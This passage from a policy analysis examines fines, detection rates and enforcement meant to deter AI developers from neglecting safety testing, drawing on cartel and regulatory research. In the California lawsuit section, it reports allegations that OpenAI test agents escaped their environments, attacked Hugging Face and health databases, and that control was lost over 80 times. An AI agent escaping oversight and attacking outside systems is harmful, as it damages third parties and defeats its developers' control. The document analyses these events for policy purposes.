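| Ormosi | European Commission cases, 1985–2009 | Capture–recapture | Mostly 10–20% |
| Park and colleagues | US Department of Justice data, 1970–2009 | Bayesian model of punishment | 9–23% |

The agreement between the three duration studies is less reassuring than it looks, because they share a flaw. Cartels also end when their members fall out or the market changes, and the duration method counts those endings as detections. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, show that the method really measures the yearly chance that a cartel ends for any reason. If k is the chance that it collapses by itself and q is the chance that the authorities discover it while it is still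 active, the method measures

1 − (1 − k)(1 − q)

and cannot separate k from q. Suppose the result is 15 percent. It could be that no cartel ever collapses and the authorities catch 15 percent a year, in which case they eventually catch every one. It could also be that about 14 percent collapse each year and the authorities catch only 1 percent. If they never discover a cartel after it has collapsed, they then catch about 6 percent of all cartels. The discovered cartels would have the same average life in both cases, so the conviction records could not show which was true.

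The 15 percent is therefore an upper limit on the detection rate, but many studies have treated it as the rate itself. Harrington admits making this mistake in earlier work. Differences among cartels can further bias the estimate in either direction, but Harrington and Wei found this bias to be modest.

The 13 to 17 percent is a yearly rate, although some writers have also read it as the share of cartels that the authorities ever catch. A company that faces a 15 percent chance of discovery each year has a 56 percent chance of being discovered within five years. At 5 percent a year, the five-year chance is 23 percent.

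García-Verdugo and colleagues calculate the smallest fine that would make a company leave a cartel by dividing its yearly illegal profit by the yearly chance of detection. At the Spanish rate of 10.7 percent, the fine has to be more than nine times the yearly profit. By the same formula, a developer that saved $100 million a year through weak testing would need to face a fine of about $935 million, or more if its yearly chance of being caught is lower than 10.7 percent.

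### How far the cartel estimates carry over to AI

Applying the cartel studies' 15 percent estimate to AI developers would be a mistake. Those studies drew on dozens or hundreds of convictions, and nobody has yet collected a comparable set of punished testing failures. A cartel also needs several companies, any of which can confess, and its customers may notice odd prices, whereas weak testing takes place within one company and usually leaves no victim. Price-fixing agreements are plainly illegal, but a regulator that finds a short test still has to show that it should have been longer.

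Developers also replace their models often, sometimes within months, which may leave regulators less time to discover neglected testing. If the yearly chance of detection were 15 percent and a regulator could discover the neglect only during a model's six months on sale, the overall chance would be about 8 percent, and the fine would have to exceed roughly $1.3 billion to justify $100 million of testing. But test records and employees' memories outlast the model, so regulators probably have longer than six months.

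Detection rates are in one respect much easier to estimate for AI than for cartels. Competition authorities don't know which industries contain cartels, but there are few frontier AI developers and regulators know who they are. A regulator could therefore estimate its own detection rate by repeating the tests behind a random sample of reports. Suppose developers publish 100 test reports in a year and the regulator checks 20 of them. If it finds serious neglect in four, there are probably about 20 bad reports in all. If tips, incidents and complaints had exposed three of those, the ordinary detection rate would be about 15 percent. The sample is so small that the number of bad reports could be anywhere from about 6 to 44, which puts the detection rate between 7 and 50 percent. That range is wide, but it would at least be based on data from AI developers, and it would narrow as the regulator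 checked more reports.

Until someone runs such checks, the best available method is probably to guess the chance of each step separately. If, for illustration, there is a 50 percent chance that news of a weak test reaches the regulator, a 50 percent chance that the regulator then investigates, and a 60 percent chance that it proves its case and collects, the overall chance is 15 percent, and the expected value of a $300 million fine is $45 million. Separating the steps makes the assumptions easier to debate and shows where money would help most. Doubling the chance of an investigation raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the fine does, and may be possible without a new law.

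### Whether certainty deters more than severity

In Becker's model, a company that cares only about the average outcome responds equally to a doubled fine and a doubled chance of paying it. Research on street crime suggests that people do not behave this way. Nagin concluded in the 2013 review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* that the evidence that certain punishment deters crime is far more consistent than the evidence that severe punishment does. Almost all the evidence on certainty concerns the chance of arrest, not what happens in court afterwards. Chalfin and McCrary, in *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and far less that it responds to the severity of sentences.

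These reviews are weak evidence about AI companies. Many offenders act on impulse, and adding years to an already long prison sentence changes only a distant and uncertain part of the punishment. A frontier developer, by contrast, has lawyers and financial planners. California's current maximum penalty is about 1 percent of the cost of the tests in the running example, so raising it from $1 million to $200 million could matter a great deal even if longer prison sentences add little deterrence.

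Research on companies is more relevant. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) combined 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. It concluded that regular inspections with some cooperation or education may substantially reduce offending, and that combinations of several measures probably have the largest effect. The studies vary widely in quality and in their definitions of an offence, so the review supports using several tools more strongly than it supports any one of them.

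Shimshack and Ward studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005) and found that an additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the reduction came from the regulator's reputation, as mills that had not been fined revised their view of how strict it was and of their own risk. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so all of them would hear of the first serious AI fine, and their lawyers would study it closely.

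The best evidence on inspections comes from California, where the workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces to inspect at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. Because the selection was random, the inspections very likely caused the difference.

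Publicity can spread the effect of an inspection to other workplaces at little cost. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator began to issue press releases about violations, generally where the fine exceeded about $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared workplaces near those fined just above the cutoff with workplaces near those fined just below it. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations at later inspections. The regulator would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement without a press release.

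The corporate studies give good reason to spend money on finding breaches and publicising them. They don't show that large fines are unnecessary, and in the water pollution study the sanction that worked was a fine. They are also harder to apply to AI, because an inspector can measure a mill's discharge or see that a machine lacks a guard, but a test report can look sound even when the testing was weak. If AI regulators inspect only documents, developers may respond mainly by improving their documents. AI accidents already get heavy press coverage, so an official press release might add less than it did for a local factory.

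### Who might discover a neglected test

Employees are in the best position to discover neglected testing. An engineer knows when managers have cut a planned month of tests to a week, which outsiders could not tell from the published report. SB 53 protects such employees from retaliation, but a whistleblower still risks their career in a small industry. Rewards could offset some of that risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. The same share of a single maximum penalty under SB 53 would be at most $300,000, probably less than many senior researchers at frontier developers earn in a year. A low penalty therefore also limits the reward a state could offer for reporting a violation.

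Developers can only report the incidents they notice, so a company with poor monitoring reports fewer. This can make the most careless developer look the safest. The legal definitions also exclude many incidents. For example, the July break-in at Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold.

Outside evaluators can find dangerous abilities that a developer's own tests missed, which is strong evidence that those tests were weak. But they usually need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and a developer may not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it. Some of evaluators' most useful information is about general practice. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under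 test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

Victims usually can't see that a test was skipped, and sometimes they don't notice the harm either. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June and the government didn't hear about it until September. For the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons, waiting for victims would defeat the purpose of testing. Companies that build products on someone else's model may notice problems earlier, and in the EU they can complain to the regulator.

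### The EU's powers to look inside a model

A regulator with its own access to models can examine them without waiting for any of these people. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force in August, sets out how the Commission can examine a general-purpose AI model. The Commission can demand access to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves) and the computers that run it. Its evaluators can have the same levels of access as the developer's own employees. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which can keep the developer from learning which dangers they are looking for.

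With this access the Commission can check a test by repeating it. If a developer reported that its model could not help with a certain attack, and independent experts get that help from it within two days, the developer will struggle to defend its testing. Finding the experts may be harder, because the Commission has to consider whether an expert has had contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months, and many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

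The Commission can order interim measures before it opens a formal case, including keeping a model off the market, if initial evidence points to a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. If a new model would raise the hypothetical lab's €20 billion in annual sales by 5 percent, a four-week block would cost the lab about €77 million in sales. That is far less than the maximum fine of €600 million, but the lab would lose the money immediately rather than after years of litigation.

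The Commission can fine a developer up to five years after a breach, or after a continuing breach ends. Each step the Commission takes in an investigation, such as requesting documents or access to the model, or inviting the developer to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to an overall limit of ten years that court proceedings can extend. A developer that ran a weak test in September 2026 could therefore still receive a fine in 2036. The long period improves the chance of discovery, since a whistleblower may come forward only after changing jobs. It adds less to deterrence because developers discount later fines. At the earlier discount rate of 15 percent a year, a $300 million fine due in ten years is worth about $74 million now, which would not justify $100 million of testing even if the developer were certain to pay.

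It is hard to predict how often the Commission will use these powers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, says the Commission's AI Office is significantly under-resourced and the unit that oversees the most capable models is small. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph also notes that developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice can expect more trust from the Commission, and others more requests for information. The chance of detection may therefore be lower for signatories, whether or not they test better.

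It is unclear whether the Commission has opened a case against any model developer since its powers began on 2 August 2026. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law applying to the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that platforms still took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating, which fits the evidence from the paper mills.

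### California's suit against OpenAI

The first big US case began with a victim. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped its test environments. In July, agents running on experimental models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports, citing the complaint, that about 700 agents joined the attack.

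OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks. According to the complaint, it also knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI and outsiders have since found similar incidents, which affected code databases, public information websites, foreign government health databases and OpenAI's own systems.

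The state learned more by questioning OpenAI than the company's public reports had revealed. Bonta announced a formal investigation about two months before the suit and served a subpoena at the end of September. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But Bonta says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Headwaters Wire reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October.

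Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October. This number may not be comparable with the 80 losses of control during testing that OpenAI reported to the state. The opening of the complaint does not define "loss of control". The 19 are cases that OpenAI chose to describe, and they may include misbehaviour outside tests. One published case could also cover several losses of control, and OpenAI gave the state its figure at a different time. The gap is a good reason for the state to demand both lists with a common definition, but it is not yet a reliable estimate of how much OpenAI left out.

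With comparable lists of incidents, Ormosi's method could give a rough estimate of how many incidents nobody has found. Suppose outside investigators independently identified 10 incidents, and 4 of them appeared on a company's list of 80. The company would seem to catch about 40 percent of incidents, which implies a total of about 200. If the company and the investigators both tend to notice the most conspicuous incidents, the true total would be higher.

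OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also said the company takes the problem seriously and has worked constructively with Bonta's office. If other developers have had similar incidents, that does not excuse OpenAI, but it matters for deterrence. When a state sues only the company whose accident became famous, other developers may conclude that they need to avoid attention rather than accidents.

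The suit relies on two old, broad areas of law instead of SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law, as the California Attorney General's Office summarises it, prohibits "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", so it can cover misleading statements about safety. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with rights shared by the whole community, and a court can order whoever caused it to put it right. Neither claim depends on SB 53's definition of a critical incident, which the state had already said the July attack did not meet. Both also allow a court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. SB 53 does penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to do the continuous monitoring its framework promised. It is unclear why the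 state did not also sue on that ground.

The broader law's maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, one four-hundredth of the maximum under SB 53 (Counsel Stack, *California § 17206*, 2026). Bonta is seeking that amount per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that the state alleges in the July attack, the total would be $88 million. If it counted each misled customer, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $5 billion.

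Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety, also using deceptive-practices and public-nuisance law. That suit seeks up to $10,000 per violation and names the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). California is also asking the court to order OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. Depending on how the court counts violations, an order that slowed OpenAI's testing by even a few weeks could cost it far more than the civil penalties.

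## Setting fines as a share of turnover for large AI companies

The civil penalties that California wants from OpenAI could come to $400,000 or $5 billion, depending on how a court counts violations. The EU avoids this problem by tying the maximum fine to the company's turnover. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of turnover for neglecting model testing. Some older EU laws allow higher fines, up to 10 percent under competition law and 4 percent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Regulators usually impose much less than the maximum.

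### The case for turnover

A regulator can read a large company's turnover from its audited accounts, but would have to estimate the harm from a skipped test or the money the company saved by skipping it. Turnover also grows with the company, so a fine set as a percentage of turnover doesn't become trivial as a fixed sum does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts sales at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at a yearly rate of $81 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty in California, in about six and a half minutes.

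A less obvious argument concerns the cost of delay. A company's existing products go on selling while a new model waits, so the company loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought. Suppose the model would raise sales by a share u and testing delays it by w weeks. If all the lost sales were profit, which overstates the loss, the delay would cost u × w/52 of a year's turnover. The maximum fine outweighs that cost if the chance of paying it exceeds

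(u × w/52) ÷ 0.03

When a fine is a share of turnover, the chance of a fine needed to justify delaying a release for safety testing doesn't depend on the company's size. For a four-week delay to a model that would raise sales by 5 percent, that chance has to exceed 13 percent, whether the company sells €1 billion or €100 billion a year. If the fine were a fixed sum, the chance would have to be higher for companies with larger sales.

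By the same formula, if the new model would raise sales by 20 percent, a 3 percent fine deters the company only if the chance of paying it exceeds 51 percent. If the model would raise sales by 40 percent, the fine is too small even if the company is certain to pay it. Large sales increases are common in this industry, and a late release can also lose customers to a rival, which raises u further.

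### Eleven days of sales, or fifteen hours

A fine of 3 percent of annual turnover equals about 11 days of sales. If revenue has tripled since the year the regulator uses to calculate the fine, it equals less than four days of current sales, and the chance of having to pay it in the first example must exceed 38 percent instead of 13 percent.

Anthropic has grown much faster than that. Its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). It took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*).

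OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, according to press reports. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts its current annualized revenue at about $50 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google and its Gemini models, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $127.58 billion, up 25 percent, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

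The table applies the 3 percent maximum to these figures. The 2026 totals are rough estimates that assume the two labs keep selling at their latest rates through December and Alphabet grows by a little over 20 percent for the year.

| Developer | 2025 revenue | Maximum fine | In current sales | Estimated 2026 revenue | Maximum fine | In current sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion | $138 million | 15 hours | $53 billion | $1.6 billion | 7 days |
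| OpenAI | $13 billion | $390 million | 3 days | $35 billion | $1.05 billion | 8 days |
| Alphabet | $403 billion | $12.1 billion | 9 days | $490 billion | $14.7 billion | 11 days |

In competition cases, the Commission uses turnover from the year before its decision, not the year before the breach. If it does the same for AI models, the 2025 figures would apply only to a decision taken in 2026, which is now very unlikely. A developer that skips a test today should therefore consider its turnover in 2027 or 2028.

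Slow enforcement can increase the threat of a fine for a fast-growing company. If turnover triples in two years, the maximum fine also triples, while discounting at 15 percent a year reduces its present value by only about a quarter. Delay reduces the threat for a lab whose sales collapse before the decision.

Turnover also depends partly on how a company records its sales. A lab that sells its models through a cloud company may record the full price the customer pays or only its own share, depending on the contract. Two labs with the same customers could therefore face different maximum fines.

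### The same conduct at a conglomerate and a specialist lab

Alphabet's maximum fine is about 88 times Anthropic's based on 2025 revenue, and about nine times based on the 2026 estimates. Half of Alphabet's third-quarter revenue came from Google Search and related advertising, which has little to do with how carefully the company tests Gemini for dangerous abilities.

In the running example, skipping the tests saves $100 million. With the maximum fine on 2025 revenue, testing is worthwhile for Alphabet if the chance of paying the fine is above 0.8 percent. The threshold is 26 percent for OpenAI and 72 percent for Anthropic. On the 2026 estimates, the thresholds fall to 0.7 percent for Alphabet, 10 percent for OpenAI and 6 percent for Anthropic.

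These comparisons assume that the Commission counts the whole group's turnover, as it does in competition cases. Article 101 of the AI Act refers only to the provider's turnover, so a conglomerate might argue that the fine should be based on the turnover of the subsidiary responsible for the model.

A conglomerate may gain more from releasing a model early, because it can put the model into its search engine, phones and office software at once. That would justify a somewhat higher maximum fine, though probably not one that rises in proportion to advertising sales. This is a better defence of the difference than the common argument that a small fine won't deter a rich company, since $200 million is worth saving for a company that maximises profit, however much else it earns.

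Competition economists have analysed the same problem. *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo, 2013) uses economic models and simulations to show how fines based on revenue treat similar offenders differently. Two companies with equal sales can earn very different profits from an offence, so the same fine may ruin one and cost the other little.

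The ceiling also distorts fines by favouring specialists, as it does in AI. In a cartel case, the Commission multiplies a share of the company's sales of the affected product by the number of years of price-fixing, then caps the fine at 10 percent of total turnover. If the share is 15 percent, a company that sells nothing else reaches the ceiling within the first year, and further years add nothing to its fine. A company that makes only 5 percent of its sales from that product would take about 13 years to reach it.

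Bageri and colleagues also found that a fine on revenue can lead a cartel to raise its price further, because selling less reduces the fine. The effect on AI developers' prices is probably negligible, because a 3 percent fine with a 15 percent chance of having to pay it has an expected value of less than half a percent of turnover.

### Compared with spending and valuation

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including both training models and serving customers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The maximum fine on its 2025 revenue would have paid for less than three days of that spending, and the estimated maximum for 2026 would have paid for about a month.

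OpenAI made an operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Together with its revenue, this implies that OpenAI spent about $21 billion in three months, or $227 million a day. The estimated maximum fine for OpenAI in 2026 is less than five days of that spending.

Alphabet invested $51.4 billion in the same quarter, mainly in data centres and equipment, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Its estimated maximum fine for 2026 would equal nearly four weeks of investment at that pace.

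The fines look smallest when compared with the companies' valuations. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that its market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion. At that day's closing price, it was worth roughly $1.7 trillion. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The estimated maximum fine for 2026 is about 0.1 percent of each company's value.

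Many of the people who decide when to release a model own shares in the company, so its valuation matters to them even though it is not cash. If releasing a model a month early raised Anthropic's share price by even 0.1 percent, shareholders would gain about as much as the largest possible fine would cost them. Anthropic could also pay the fine without difficulty, since it has $131 billion in funds even before the share sale, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

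### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

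If Anthropic released its next model six weeks late, it would lose only the extra sales from that model, because it would keep selling its existing ones. Anthropic currently sells about $9.3 billion every six weeks, so the delay would cost it about $470 million if the new model would raise sales by 5 percent, or about $1.9 billion if it would raise them by 20 percent. The larger loss is more than the estimated maximum fine for 2026.

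The delay saves Anthropic little on computing. According to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), about 80 percent of a $518 billion set of commitments is either impossible to cancel or must be paid regardless of how much computing Anthropic uses. Anthropic can, however, use the spare computers to serve customers or run smaller experiments.

Those figures assume that starting six weeks late means finishing six weeks late, which may be wrong. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a forecasting group's estimate that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A three-day delay to a model that raised sales by 20 percent would cost Anthropic about $133 million. The true cost could be anywhere between that amount and the six-week figures.

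No known fine explains the decision, so Anthropic must have had other reasons. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its founders also control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, which makes it hard for outside shareholders to stop them. Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive, because a thief who copied the weights would get a product that cost billions to develop.

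The decision was hard to predict from Anthropic's documents. Mowshowitz had interpreted the October prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later it delayed training unilaterally, though for a limited time and on terms it chose.

The case shows why someone designing a fine should not credit the law with every delay. Most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Fines probably increase safety efforts most at the labs least inclined to make them voluntarily, and we can learn very little about those labs from one company's pause.

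### Whether large antitrust fines have deterred cartels

Europe has decades of experience with large turnover-capped fines on cartels, and economists disagree about whether they are large enough. In *Fines Against Hard Core Cartels in Europe*, Combe and Monnier (2011) compared the European Commission's fines on several dozen cartels with estimates of the cartels' illegal profits. They concluded that many fines were smaller than the profit, and that fines were generally too low to deter cartels, given that some escape detection.

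Allain, Boyer and colleagues (2011) replied in *The Determination of Optimal Fines in Cartel Cases* that a good share of the fines were high enough. Much of the disagreement comes from how to account for the chance of detection. Suppose a cartel earns €10 million a year for six years and faces a 15 percent chance of detection each year. Dividing all six years' profit by 15 percent gives a fine of €400 million. The formula that García-Verdugo and colleagues used for Spain divides only one year's profit by 15 percent, which gives €67 million. Their approach fits a company that can leave the cartel at any time. Both calculations depend on detection rates that nobody knows well.

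Evidence on repeat offending is just as disputed. Connor (2010), in *Recidivism Revealed*, counted hundreds of companies that had taken part in more than one international cartel since 1990, which suggests that fines had failed to deter them. Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2011) objected in *Recidivism Eliminated* that many of these cartels had overlapped in time, so a company could have joined several before it was punished for any of them. They found that since 1999 no company had offended again after an American conviction.

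They gave much of the credit to prison sentences for individual managers, which suggests that fines on companies may deserve less credit than the totals imply. They worked for the US Justice Department's antitrust division, so they were judging their own agency, and their count would miss any cartel that is still secret. Even so, their definition is the right one for testing deterrence.

### Privacy fines: the maximum, the amount imposed and the amount paid

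The largest GDPR fine was well below the maximum of 4 percent of turnover. In 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Meta's turnover in the previous year was about $117 billion, so the fine was about 1.1 percent of turnover.

By the start of 2026 the Irish regulator had imposed about €4 billion in GDPR fines, mostly on Meta and TikTok, but according to press reports it had collected only about €20 million. Irish law requires a court to confirm a fine before the regulator can collect it, and the companies have appealed against the large fines. The European Commission will probably collect a larger share of its AI fines, because companies that appeal against its competition fines normally have to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

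If the Commission fined Anthropic the same fraction of its maximum possible fine as the Irish regulator fined Meta, the fine would be about $440 million, based on Anthropic's estimated maximum for 2026. If Anthropic had a 15 percent chance of paying it, the expected fine would be $66 million, which would not justify spending $100 million on testing.

There is little good evidence that GDPR fines changed companies' conduct, partly because the law introduced new duties and new fines together. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites. When the law took effect in May 2018, the average number of outside technology companies that a site shared visitors' data with fell by about 15 percent. It was back at its old level by the end of the year, when regulators had still imposed very few large fines. Companies may have feared the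 maximum fine at first and then relaxed, though other explanations are possible.

A French case looks more like direct deterrence. In January 2022 the French privacy regulator announced a €150 million fine against Google for making it harder to refuse tracking cookies than to accept them, and threatened a further €100,000 for each day Google failed to fix this. Google announced a "reject all" button within four months. The fine was imposed under a separate privacy law, not the GDPR. The daily sum was tiny for Google, so the clear order and the prospect of more fines may have mattered more than the amounts.

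### When a fine also damages a reputation

A fine can cost a company more than the amount of the fine if customers and investors lose trust. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, measured this effect using penalties imposed by British financial regulators. The regulators announced a case only when they imposed the penalty, so the share price that day reflected all the news. On average, companies lost almost nine times as much value through damage to their reputation as they paid in penalties.

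But those losses occurred only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. When it had harmed other people, the share price, if anything, rose slightly.

In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies breaking American environmental laws lost about as much market value as they had to pay in fines, damages and clean-up costs. They found little sign of a further loss from damaged reputation.

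The likely reason is that customers and investors punish a company by taking their money elsewhere when they expect it to treat them badly. Customers who learn that a bank cheated its depositors have reason to leave, while those who learn that a factory poisoned a distant river may disapprove but still get a product as good as before. People who live by the river usually buy nothing from the factory, so they have no business to withdraw.

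GDPR fines are consistent with this, since the victims are usually the company's own users. Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, found that share prices fell by about 1 percent in the days around the announcement of a fine. For most of the companies, the loss in market value far exceeded the fine. The sample was small, and a few days of share prices are a noisy measure.

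AI developers can harm both their customers and people who have never dealt with them. A developer whose model leaks business customers' data would probably lose sales even without a fine. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims may never have used it, so the developer might lose far fewer sales, and the law would have to supply most of the incentive to test for that danger.

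The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July falls in between, since the victim was an outsider but customers who run such agents might fear for their own systems. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent that quarter, so customers clearly did not leave in large numbers. But new models and price cuts could easily have hidden some loss of trust, and sales then stopped growing in October and November.

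A regulator shouldn't multiply a planned fine by nine to estimate how much value a company would lose, even where customers are the victims. The British penalties were mostly small relative to the size of the companies that paid them, and much of the lost value came from the news of the misconduct itself, so doubling the fine would not double that loss.

### Training cost, gain or harm instead of turnover

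California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have capped fines at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average market prices, and at 30 percent for later violations. These penalties would have applied to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

The maximum fine here depends on the cost of the model's computing instead of the company's turnover. For a model that used $1 billion of computing, Alphabet, Anthropic and a lab with no sales would all face a maximum of $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. Under Article 101, the maximum for the lab with no sales is only €15 million.

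The bill's weakness was its low percentages. A 10 percent penalty on a $1 billion model is $100 million, which only equals what the developer saves by skipping the tests in the running example, even if it is certain to pay. Training cost is also a poor measure of danger, because as methods improve, a later model may be more capable but cost less to train. Developers and regulators would argue over which experiments and later rounds of training count toward that cost.

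Penalties based on gain or harm avoid these mismatches, but they require the estimates discussed earlier. A turnover ceiling can also limit a harm-based fine. Based on the 2026 turnover estimates, the Commission could impose the $4 billion penalty from the earlier example on Alphabet, but not on OpenAI or Anthropic, whose ceilings would be below that amount.

Australia's competition law sets a company's maximum penalty at the largest of A$50 million, three times the benefit from the breach or, if a court cannot determine the benefit, 30 percent of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach. An AI law could borrow this structure, using turnover only when nobody can work out what the developer saved. This seems better than using turnover alone, mainly because the maximum would rise when a delay was worth far more than 11 days of sales.

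### Daily penalties, withdrawal and personal liability

Once a regulator has found a breach, the developer is likely to have to pay, so a daily penalty only has to exceed what the developer gains each day by continuing. The EU's Digital Services Act allows daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover. For Anthropic's estimated turnover in 2026, that would be about $7.3 million a day, compared with the $1 million per violation in the proposed FRONTIER Act. If an untested model raised Anthropic's sales by 5 percent, it would bring in about $11 million a day at its current rate of sales, so the larger penalty would work only if the profit on those sales were less than the penalty.

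Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors for setting an amount, but the paragraph that gives the Commission its powers refers only to fines. The Commission may therefore be unable to impose daily penalties on model developers without a change in the law.

An order to withdraw a model scales with the developer's revenue better than any fine, because the developer loses whatever the model would have earned from that day on. The regulator needn't estimate the amount or rely on a previous year's accounts. However, customers lose the model too, so a regulator may hesitate to withdraw one that hospitals and software companies rely on, and developers who expect it to hesitate will not fear the threat. A regulator can more easily block a new model before release or restrict only the dangerous ability, so developers are probably more likely to believe those threats.

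Personal liability targets the managers who decide to cut safety tests short. Polinsky and Shavell argued in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* (1993) that fines on a company can be too weak to deter its employees, because the harshest thing most employers can do to them is dismiss them. American antitrust law allows up to ten years in prison for price-fixing. British banking rules, in force since 2016, assign areas of responsibility to named senior managers, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

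An AI law could similarly require a named executive to confirm before each release that the company had run the tests its published framework promised. Fines alone would do little to deter some executives. A founder who owns 1 percent of a $1.7 trillion company has $17 billion in shares, so a ban on running an AI company would matter far more to them than a $1 million fine. The law would also have to stop companies from reimbursing executives for fines, which American corporate law often permits.

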